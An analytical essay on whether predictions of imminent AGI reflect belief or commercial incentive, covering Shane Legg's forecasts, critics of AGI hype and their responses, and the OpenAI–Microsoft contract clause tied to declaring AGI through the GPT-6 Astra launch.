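Legg is the best example for those who answer the demand-driven critique by saying that belief came first. He published his forecast before he had a company and has repeated it ever since. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009), then a researcher at University College London, wrote that he had been predicting for ten years that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025.

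| Date | Legg's position | His forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2008 | Before DeepMind | Roughly human-level AGI in 2025 |
| December 2009 | Researcher in London | Most likely year 2025, average 2028, 90% chance that it falls between 2018 and 2036 |
| December 2011 | Co-founder of DeepMind | Unchanged, plus an "impressive proto-AGI" within 8 years |
| December 2025 | Chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind | 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, with full AGI three to six years after it arrives |
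| September 2026 | The same | 50% by 2028, unchanged |
| November 2026 | The same | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |

His reasons in 2009 were technical. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020, but they reached that speed in 2022. He also guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something that could do the job of the brain's cortex. He predicted a proto-AGI that would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language, but no single system clearly did all of that by the end of 2019.

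The comments under the 2009 post are good evidence that Legg was sincere. A reader, Carl Shulman, pointed out that MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum strongly disagreed with Legg's dates. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right." Someone who believes in early AGI because it suits him does not usually hope to be wrong. Legg also said that the few people he had asked gave similar estimates, but that this was quite likely due to selection bias.

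Keeping the same date for so long is not quite the same as keeping the same belief. In 2011 Legg described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates, with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028. Counting from the end of 2011, the peak is 13 years away and the mean 16. The median of such a curve, the date by which AGI has an even chance of having arrived, is

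13^(1/3) × 16^(2/3) ≈ 14.9 years,

or late 2026. The same curve gives a 57.4% chance of AGI before the start of 2028 and 49.8% by late November 2026. If AGI has not arrived by that November, the chance that it comes in the remaining 13 months is

(0.574 − 0.498) ÷ (1 − 0.498) ≈ 15%.

Somebody who had adopted Legg's forecast in 2011 and learned nothing since would therefore now say 15%. Legg provisionally says 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Most of his confidence must come from what he has seen since 2011, while building and then working for a company that sells AI. His record as an early believer can't justify the higher number, though the progress of those years may well do so.

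Legg's definition may also have changed. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI covers everything the human mind can achieve, including new scientific theories. The "roughly human level" in his 2009 forecast could mean either. If it meant something closer to full AGI, his forecast has slipped by several years.

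In September 2026 Legg rejected statements by Brockman and Huang that AGI had arrived, though accepting them would have made his forecast look good, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) reported from an interview with the Financial Times. He said he did not think Astra met even OpenAI's own definition. This was convenient for his employer, Google, which competes with OpenAI, but it is also what his forecast implied.

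### When believers found investors

By 2009 Legg was already thinking about how to pay for AGI. The forum post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes his proposal for "a kind of AGI VC [venture capital] company" that would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. He argued that this was safer than relying on one tightly controlled project.

In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Peter Thiel, one of their early investors, had already given money to a non-profit institute concerned with superintelligence, so the founders did not have to convince him from scratch. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI followed at the end of 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, from Thiel and Elon Musk among others. It had no shares to sell at first, but it had to attract donors and researchers. The AI Now Institute, drawing on a report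 by the journalist Brian Merchant, says that OpenAI and similar companies first used "AGI" as shorthand for their goal and later made it "central to their marketing efforts".

The term AGI was a career risk in 2009, but six years later it could attract a billion dollars in pledges. The early believers had not changed their minds to get the money, so the demand-driven critique doesn't explain where the idea came from. It better explains what happened next, because thousands of people joined these companies after belief in AGI had started to pay, and Legg's blog posts don't show what those people would have thought without the money.

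Money also affected which of the early believers the public knows about. Another commenter on Legg's 2009 post, Tim Tyler, had published his own estimate in 2008 and noted that the two of them agreed "to the year". Newspapers now report Legg's forecast when he restates it, but hardly anyone has heard of Tyler's. Legg earned some of this attention, since DeepMind later mastered Go and did Nobel-winning work on proteins. But this work took a great deal of capital, which investors gave to people who already thought AGI was within reach.

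## What do critics argue, and what do researchers reply?

Investors helped decide which believers in AGI became famous. Some critics argue that money has also shaped the idea of AGI itself, because it is easier to raise money for a vague, distant goal than for a specific one.

### Promises that nobody can check yet

Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves of the Open University of Catalonia argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that ordinary hype does not last long. A company promotes a product, people try it, and the excitement fades if it disappoints them. He uses "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Because nobody can verify such promises yet, they can keep attracting attention and money for much longer.

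He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the hype about AGI. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, international power, human survival and ethics. Uncertainty puts most investors off, but venture capitalists back companies without profits in the hope that a few will grow enormously. They need a story about a huge market, and a vague technology makes such a story easier to tell. If a new kind of insulin fails, its maker has little else to offer, while a company working towards AGI can change its product, its target date or its definition of AGI and carry on. Hanna told the Californian broadcaster KQED that AI hype also depends on the fear of missing out.

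This explains well why investors tolerate vagueness. But the claims are easier to check than Belsunces suggests, because several of his own examples have dates. He cites Legg's 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and Hassabis's statement that AGI will begin to happen in 2030. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If that means 2,000 to 5,000 days, he meant some time between early 2030 and mid-2038. Amodei's forecast is harder to check, since he said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

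Belsunces also writes that changes in these dates often reflect funding cycles and competition, but he does not compare the dates with the funding. The events of 2025 suggest that research results matter too. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recalls that forecasts of AGI became much shorter early that year, after OpenAI released the first models that reason step by step before answering. In the second half of the year, forecasts became longer than they had been at the start, although investors were still interested. OpenAI had raised up to $40 billion in April, then a record for a private technology company, and spending on data centres kept rising. Many experts shortened their forecasts again in early 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. The charity encourages people to work on the risks of AI, so near dates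 suit it, but it reported the swing in both directions. Wiblin was describing the mood among people who follow AI, so his account is weak evidence about executives' views.

The paper also misdates the open letter that called for a pause in training large models. It places the letter six days after Altman's Senate testimony of May 16, 2023, and uses the two events to explain a wave of press coverage, but the letter came out on March 22, almost two months before the hearing. A more serious weakness is that Belsunces assumes AGI is technically infeasible. His argument about what investors gain doesn't depend on this assumption, and the progress of language models since he wrote has made it harder to defend.

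### A vague word that attracts public support

Hanna and Bender think the vagueness of AGI helps executives avoid accountability while they collect private and public money. They argue that once people accept that AGI is coming, a program that is good at predicting words starts to look like an answer to unrelated social problems. They give the example of Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who suggested that AI could help with traffic and homelessness. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has argued that people are not organised well enough to solve climate change, so it makes sense to build more data centres and let AI solve it.

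The AI Now Institute objects that Schmidt's argument doesn't explain how AGI would solve the problem. Promoters of earlier technical fixes had to give such an explanation, but promoters of AGI can say that a sufficiently intelligent machine will work it out. The institute also worries about who counts as an expert. Nurses know a lot about whether a particular program helps their patients, but in a debate about a future machine that can do everything, people who build AI seem better qualified than nurses, even about nursing.

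Bender (2026) traces the problem to the name of the field. John McCarthy introduced "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. Bender says it was a marketing term even then, because McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label that would unite their varied projects, appeal to a funder and set them apart from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field. That may be true, but scientists usually choose attractive names for the research they propose in grant applications, and many go on to carry it out.

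Hanna and Bender name two political effects of promising AGI: the Stargate data centres, and the House of Representatives' vote in May 2025 for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Both examples are weaker than they look, because Stargate's founders planned to raise its $500 billion mainly from private investors, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. They do show that politicians listen to such promises. Governments can also help AI companies without spending much. The AI Now Institute says that American administrations have used executive authority and deliberate inaction to give American companies an advantage.

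One reply comes from writers who share many of the critics' political aims. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans objects to the view that language models are merely fancy autocomplete. He holds Bender largely responsible for its popularity, since she helped to coin the phrase "stochastic parrots" for programs that talk without knowing anything. As Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, summarises him, the left is leaving the politics of AI to a populist right that takes the technology seriously. Bracy, a progressive herself, agrees that her side risks losing this battle. (Transformer belongs to a journalism organisation whose funders include groups worried about AI risk, so it has an interest in readers taking AI seriously.)

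Some opponents of the industry also object to the focus on hype. Blix, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, accepts that there is plenty of hype but calls it "dangerously inadequate" to focus on exposing it while an AI job crisis unfolds. An employer can replace a worker with a program whether or not the program understands anything. This objection is about tactics and does not rebut the charge that companies profit from talk of AGI, but it gives people who make that charge a reason to be accurate about what AI can do.

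The AI Now Institute's 2025 report cited scholars who believe that large models can never be intelligent in the way that people "or even bumble-bees" are, because they cannot create anything and can only remix what people have made. The report was not accurate enough on this point, because AI systems have produced a good deal of new mathematics. In an early example, Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system built on language models, had found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices in 48 steps. The best comparable method, from 1969, needed 49.

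The report also dismissed FrontierMath as a test of a "very narrow ability" to answer closed questions. Astra's near-perfect score does not refute that objection, because answering closed questions is different from curing cancer. But the institute's claim that the mythology of AGI "masks the shallowness of today's AI models" has become less convincing. The institute could drop that claim without weakening its argument much, since a company can profit from talk of AGI whether its models are shallow or not.

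### Attention taken away from present harms

*AGI Hype* argues that companies benefit when lawmakers worry about AGI instead of copyright, transparency and the concentration of power. It reasons that if AGI does not arrive, laws about present AI would restrict companies, while laws aimed at AGI would leave them almost free. If AGI does arrive, nobody can say which kind of law would have suited them better. A company that cares only about profit should therefore prefer that governments focus on AGI, whatever it privately believes about the technology.

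This works only if laws aimed at AGI do little harm to companies in the meantime. A compulsory licence for training large models, or a pause, would hurt developers even if AGI never came. The author replies that governments rarely pass such laws because they see AGI as an asset in a race with other countries, but these political conditions could change.

The argument also assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the links between the steps in this reasoning. Critics say that talk of human extinction caused a rush of investment in AI, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did attract investment, that would not show that anyone neglected present harms as a result. The paper concedes that executives who resist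 regulation and recommend self-regulation could cause distraction, as could abstract warnings that explicitly play down current problems. It adds that OpenAI's agreements seem to restrict discussion of all harms, which would be odd if the company were using one kind of harm to hide another.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports experimental work in which Hoes and Gilardi showed people stories about existential risk. The stories made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms. This is evidence against the claim that such stories distract individuals from current harms. A parliamentary committee may be different because it has a fixed number of hearings and staff, and Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

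Some lawmakers address both the current harms of AI and the risks of more advanced systems. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI used in hiring and lending as well as the most powerful general-purpose models. The American senator Bernie Sanders, who has campaigned for decades about wages and corporate power, hosted a panel in 2026 on the existential threat of AI. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, treated this as a descent into "doomerism". But Sanders is a critic of the AI companies, so his concern fits poorly with the view that fear of AGI mainly serves them.

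In the comments under *AGI Hype*, a reader who thinks AGI is near argues that the best way to prepare for it may be to deal with current harms first, because similar mechanisms cause both those harms and the risks from AGI. The author replies that governments should weigh evidence from across the field rather than rely on Altman's word, and divide their effort between short-term and long-term risks. By then the two disagree about little, since neither defends the companies and both would decide how much to prepare for AGI based on how likely it is.

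### Whether AGI is a good goal for research

Researchers could accept that AGI is possible and still think they should not aim for it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of AGI worsens six traps. The one closest to the demand-driven critique is the "goal lottery", in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead a field to adopt a goal without enough scientific or social merit to justify it. They suspect this happened with the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, since investors reward economic value but scientists have no special reason to.

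The other traps are ways a vague goal harms research. Researchers assume they agree because they use the same word. They can interpret almost any result as progress because nobody specified beforehand what would count as failure. They treat the choice of which abilities matter as purely technical, although it depends on values. They put off deciding what a system is for by calling it general. And they leave out people from other fields and people the systems will affect, because a machine expected to master every subject seems to make outside expertise unnecessary. The paper recommends many specific goals, chosen by a wider group.

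Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the best alternative to their own view, which is to keep AGI as the goal and define it better. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed levels of AGI, similar to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, and tried to separate disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that this may avoid some of the traps, and that they cannot rule out that such efforts will succeed. They reply that people like AGI as a goal because it offers the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the words "intelligence" and "general" will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them.

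A stronger reply is that aiming for generality has worked. Researchers used to build separate programs to translate, summarise and answer questions, and a single model trained on a broad mixture of text now does all three better. The goal therefore had technical merit as well as commercial appeal. One of the paper's own examples also lends some support to this reply. The paper attributes the long neglect of neural networks to a goal lottery, but the researchers who kept working on them through those decades had an ambition that many colleagues considered inflated.

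The paper is also sceptical of ARC, the series of tests that includes ARC-AGI-3. Its creator, François Chollet, designed it partly to encourage new approaches, but the paper predicted that media attention would turn it into another race for high scores. OpenAI did later advertise Astra's score, but Astra achieved it on unfamiliar problems, so the race also produced a real ability.

Some of the sixteen authors work at Google, which is trying to build AGI, and others work at Hugging Face, which hosts models from many developers and would benefit from a field with many approaches. Whether they are right about research goals doesn't affect when AGI could arrive, since a bad goal can still be achievable.

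### Pressure inside the safety community

In 2019, critics close to the AI safety community argued that its members, many of whom work in non-profit organisations, also have a financial incentive to predict that AGI will arrive soon. People can benefit from such predictions without selling AI, they pointed out, because a project attracts more money if it might matter soon. The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2009 that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. The European Union later backed his Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of more than €1 billion, but the project ended in 2023 without producing such a brain.

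These critics were also troubled by secrecy. Some safety researchers said that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but kept part of their reasoning private, because publishing it might help somebody build AGI sooner. Withholding it could be responsible, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the reasoning is sound. If the researchers also need donations, outsiders have some reason to suspect that the private reasoning is weak.

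Critics also complained about how the field treated its doubters. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI in 1965, many researchers at MIT avoided being seen at lunch with him. Half a century later, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed the weaknesses of deep learning (the training of large neural networks), some prominent researchers told him to offer solutions instead. If critics must offer a plan for building better AI, the field will hear from few people who think nobody has one.

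People who disagreed replied that social pressure also pushed AGI predictions towards later dates. In 2019 most AI researchers still associated early dates with hype, and those who remembered earlier funding collapses feared another. Someone could therefore have written a similar essay about bias towards late dates. Deciding which bias was larger would require measuring both, which neither side did.

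In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, estimated that AI able to transform the economy had an even chance of arriving by about 2050. The forecast offers a small test of donors' influence, since one would expect an earlier date if their interests had controlled the result. In a later discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a participant who had re-examined the forecast noted that only one study of the speed of algorithmic progress existed at the time, so Cotra had little room to adjust her estimate of that speed. By her own account she rounded the estimate down, which made the date later. The participant thinks her forecast would have been far too late even if she had rounded up.

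Early dates for AGI have also seemed more plausible since 2019. Some people who shared the critics' suspicions now concede that they badly underestimated AI and that its enthusiasts, whatever their motives, were right about the direction. The forecast of AGI within 20 years runs until 2039, so nobody can yet call it wrong.

### Believers with less to sell

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thinks AI companies make claims that justify their spending. They "made these big investments, and they have to pay off", he says in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025). In the same article, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, points to a selection effect, in which people who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies.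 His programme also has more work if people take AGI seriously, although it sells them nothing.

Defenders of early dates often point to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning who now warn about powerful AI. Both have interests of their own. Hinton sold a start-up to Google in 2013, worked there for ten years and was an early investor in Cohere, which sells language models. Bengio co-founded Element AI, which the software company ServiceNow bought in 2020. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit developing safer forms of AI, with about $30 million from donors. Both also helped invent the methods that would deserve much of the credit if AGI were built.

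These interests do not explain the timing of their views very well. In December 2018, Hinton was on Google's payroll and said AGI was nowhere close. He used to think it was 30 to 50 years away or more. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and he soon gave a range of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". He therefore moved towards the view that would have suited his financial interests at Google as he gave up his salary there, the opposite of what we would expect if money had biased his reasoning. Bengio also shortened his estimate sharply in 2023, two years before he had a non-profit to fund.

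Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but he disagrees with them. In early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the news agency AFP that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI. His statement did not help Meta, which was spending heavily on such models, but it did help his own research on world models. At the end of that year, he left to start a company that builds them. Anyone who counted only the opinions of people without a stake would have to ignore all three researchers.

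Staff who gave up money offer a better test of sincerity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who expected AGI soon, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected this to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, so he did not lose his. But he did not know that when he refused, so his refusal is still evidence that he believed what he was saying about the company. He now leads a non-profit that publishes AI forecasts, and its donors and readers would have less reason to care about its work if it predicted AGI in 2070.

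Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also left OpenAI in 2024, has gone in the opposite direction. He became known for a long essay that predicted very fast AI progress, and he now runs an investment fund that bets on AI. The fund gives him a large financial interest in other people being optimistic about AI, but it is also some evidence that he is sincere, since he loses money if he is wrong.

Critics can less easily dismiss former sceptics as people who always believed. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalls attending a 2015 conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. He was alarmed that so many of them talked about AI, and wrote an article for Vox warning that this could draw them away from helping poor people and animals. He now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong, partly because he assumed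 that banks, insurers and leading computer scientists would already be preparing if AI were about to matter so much. They weren't, and he now thinks they are worse at prediction than he had supposed.

Matthews discloses that he works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy. Two of the three people he remembers meeting now have a more direct interest. Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell shapes the personality of its model, Claude. Matthews credits them only with correctly predicting that AI would improve quickly and become hugely important, which is a weaker claim than a date for AGI.

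Together, these cases make it hard to argue that people expect AGI soon only because they are paid to. They are weaker evidence that the expectation is correct. Journalists quote Hinton partly because it is surprising for a founder of the field to fear it, so his fame is a poor guide to how many of his colleagues agree.

### What a motive cannot show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. A reader who thinks AGI is near raises this objection to *AGI Hype*, writing that the incentive to exaggerate "doesn't change my prediction". The author agrees and states that the post takes no position on when AGI will arrive.

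The reply works better for arguments than for testimony. If Legg publishes a trend in computing power and derives a date from it, anyone can check the trend and the calculation, and his shares in Google's parent company don't affect either. Outsiders can't check an executive's claims about an unreleased model, so the executive's interests matter. The same applies to non-profit researchers who keep their reasons secret. Many statements about AGI combine argument and testimony, so a listener can check the argument but must decide how far to trust the testimony.

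Motives also help predict what companies will do. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, recalls a search engineer's prediction that Google's advertisements would slowly come to resemble its search results. Each small step would earn more money, and none would be big enough for opponents inside the company to stop. Luu says this happened. But the engineer was predicting Google's decisions, which depend on its incentives. Incentives have much less influence on whether a technology will work, although they affect how much people spend on developing it.

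Anyone who rejects claims because of the speaker's interests must treat sceptics the same way. Bender is best known for the "stochastic parrots" paper, and her publisher uses it to promote *The AI Con*, her £22 book with Hanna. By May 2026 the two had also made 78 episodes of a podcast about AI hype. They would find it embarrassing to say that language models now understand language. None of this shows that they are wrong about who profits from AGI.

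Some sceptical arguments concern the evidence for imminent AGI rather than anyone's motives or the limits of models. In the comments on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a 2026 forum post, one sceptic questions whether AI companies' revenue is such evidence. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026, a factor of 300. If it grew by the same factor in each of the next two three-year periods, it would reach $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, about 24 times today's world economy. The trend must therefore break at some point, and the sceptic argues that nobody can say when without a theory of what the technology will be able to do. High revenue could also come from narrow AI.

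Another participant answers that the trend does not have to continue for that long. The participant quotes an AI-generated estimate that knowledge work costs the world about $35 trillion a year, and suggests that AI is worth perhaps six times what customers pay for it. On those figures, AI companies would need about $6 trillion in revenue to replace all knowledge work. Anthropic alone would reach that in under three years if it kept growing at the same rate. The participant would treat even $1 trillion to $3 trillion in revenue, with strong growth, as fairly strong evidence of AGI or something as transformative.

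The sceptic offered to bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue would be below $200 billion on June 1, 2027, with the loser giving about $20 to the winner's chosen charity. The result will show whether the growth continued for another year, but the sceptic could lose without having to accept that AGI is near.

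## What happened when a contract tied money to the arrival of AGI?

OpenAI and Microsoft tied billions of dollars to the arrival of AGI. From 2019 to April 2026, their agreement included a clause that would have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. This clause makes it possible to work out what each company stood to gain or lose from a declaration of AGI, and to compare that with what its executives said in public.

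### A licence for everything short of AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing power and said that building a product to cover its costs "would mean changing our focus", as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. It planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", mainly through Microsoft. OpenAI would keep AGI for itself, and its non-profit board would decide when AGI had arrived.

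The two companies could sign this contract without agreeing about AGI. OpenAI had promised that AGI would benefit all of humanity, which would be hard to arrange if Microsoft held the rights to it. Microsoft would lose something valuable only if AGI arrived while it still depended on OpenAI, so an investor who thought AGI was decades away, or impossible, would have considered this a small concession.

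The board could have kept OpenAI's best technology from Microsoft by declaring AGI, but it would have risked losing the partner that paid for the computers. It therefore had little reason to declare AGI until OpenAI could manage without Microsoft. OpenAI had capped the profits its investors could earn, and in 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined it building a superintelligence, paying them the capped amount and then parting ways with them.

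Elon Musk, who was not a party to the contract and had recently founded a rival company, xAI, was the first to try to use the clause. In February 2024 he asked a Californian court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and that Microsoft's licence therefore did not cover it. His complaint quoted the Microsoft researchers who had called GPT-4 an early and incomplete form of AGI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that GPT-4 was not AGI, because people still did vastly more of the economy's work than it did. This answer suited both OpenAI and Microsoft, but it was also correct under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Musk withdrew the suit that June.

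### AGI as $100 billion in profits

By then the companies also had a private definition. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an agreement they made in 2023, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems were capable of generating the maximum profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion. Other reports said the contract called this "sufficient AGI".

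The figure makes more sense as a repayment condition than as a measure of intelligence. Microsoft was one of those early investors, so it would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay it in full, even if OpenAI made a research breakthrough before then.

The test referred to a system's "ability" to earn $100 billion, so OpenAI could have argued that a system met it long before the money arrived. A test based on profits already earned would have put AGI far in the future, because OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year. Wired reported in June 2025 that Microsoft had to approve any finding of "sufficient AGI," but that OpenAI's board could still declare AGI on its own under the charter's definition, which would have cut Microsoft off from newer technology.

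OpenAI had more reason to threaten to declare AGI in 2025 than in 2019. It had large revenues, reportedly paid Microsoft 20% of them, and needed Microsoft's consent to become a more conventional company. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had considered whether an AI coding agent would be enough to invoke the clause. Even if nobody intended to invoke it, the possibility gave OpenAI something to bargain with.

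The clause may also have affected what OpenAI published. Wired described an unreleased OpenAI paper that set out five levels of AI capability. Some of its sources thought publishing the paper could make it harder to declare AGI later, and so weaken OpenAI in the negotiations. OpenAI denied holding the paper back to protect the partnership. If the sources were right, a commercial interest led the company to say less about AGI in public, whereas critics of hype usually worry that such interests lead companies to say more.

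Microsoft's public position closely matched its interest. A declaration of AGI could only cost it money, and in February 2025 Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI as benchmark hacking. Altman's motives are harder to infer. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we ...", which helped with both investors and negotiations. In August, while the talks were still going on, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". That remark is hard to explain as a negotiating tactic, because playing down the term would usually make Microsoft less worried about a declaration.

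### The expert panel

The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any made after AGI. Three things still depended on the panel:

- Microsoft's right to be the only cloud company selling direct access to OpenAI's models
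- OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise end in 2030

Microsoft also received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, which reduced but did not eliminate its financial interest in AGI being verified later. At the reported 20% rate, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $2 billion for every $10 billion of revenue. If the panel verified AGI and the payments stopped, Microsoft would lose that $2 billion, but its 27% share of the money OpenAI kept would be $0.54 billion. Ignoring tax, Microsoft would be $1.46 billion worse off.

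On paper, OpenAI still had a good reason to declare AGI, but the panel made it risky to do so on weak evidence, because a public rejection would have embarrassed the company. That risk would have made a declaration under these rules more credible than a remark at a press briefing.

The agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, which the earlier contract had restricted. Nadella had spent the year playing down talk of AGI, but within two weeks of the agreement the company announced a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, its head of AI. This is some of the clearest evidence in this history that a contract affected how a company talked, although it also changed what Microsoft was allowed to build.

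On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. They had a reason to say so that day, because OpenAI was announcing a $50 billion investment from Amazon, Microsoft's largest competitor in cloud computing. Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion when "certain conditions" were met. The announcement did not specify the conditions, but The Information had reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. If the report was accurate, this was a second contract that rewarded OpenAI for reaching AGI, this time by requiring its partner to pay more.

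### Why the clause ended

The AGI clause was dropped because of the Amazon deal, not because anyone was about to declare AGI. OpenAI planned to offer AI products on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this would break their contract. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes personally over several weeks. OpenAI could have escaped the exclusivity by persuading a panel that AGI had arrived, but rewriting the agreement was much quicker.

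Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but the total is now capped. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is non-exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI 20% of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models.

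The April agreement let OpenAI sell through any cloud company. It also changed Microsoft's interest in talk of AGI, because a declaration that AGI had arrived could no longer stop the payments Microsoft received. Anything that raised OpenAI's value would also raise the value of Microsoft's shares in it.

OpenAI now had almost nothing to lose by claiming AGI, since it would no longer anger its partner or have to convince a panel. It also had one less reason to make the claim, because AGI would no longer reduce its payments.

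### The Astra launch

Altman had said that summer AGI was very close, but a few days before GPT-6 Astra launched on September 3, he called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term". Brockman then closed the launch briefing by welcoming reporters to the AGI era.

Brockman hedged a good deal before that line. Siegler quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". On whether Astra would mark the arrival of AGI, he told reporters, "I think it might be about this model", according to Fried. His most direct comment was "I think we're there", which Constantin (2026) quotes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

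The two executives do not strictly contradict each other. After April, the term "AGI" had no role in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and OpenAI could still use it as a marketing term. Siegler makes roughly this argument and sees no downside. He was still disappointed that OpenAI was so flippant about a word it had largely made important itself. For years OpenAI had told donors, employees and governments that AGI was its purpose. If Altman considers the term irrelevant, they might reasonably ask what has replaced AGI as that purpose.

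OpenAI did have a much better model to show. According to Franzen, OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark said that the company's tests during training pointed to a larger jump from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to Astra than from earlier models to Sol. OpenAI also said that Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

The launch results for GPT-6 Astra left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks. GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output, so it matches the charter's definition of AGI more closely than a set of puzzles does. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists the omission among the reasons to doubt how much Astra proves. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the released results do not establish how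 well Astra does across this wider range of work.

OpenAI may have left out the GDPval score because it was disappointing, or because older models already did so well on the test that a new result would no longer be impressive. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten experienced professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. The new model's launch post did include other tests of office work and computer use, but none of them covers whole jobs. OpenAI also offered no estimate like the one Kwon relied on in 2024, when he compared how much of the economy's work people and GPT-4 did.

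### What the ARC-AGI-3 score measures

OpenAI gave more prominence to ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI models scored 0.26%, according to ARC Prize (2026).

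In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports very different results for Astra under two test setups. The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second setup, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard setup | Cost, Provider Adapter |
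|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

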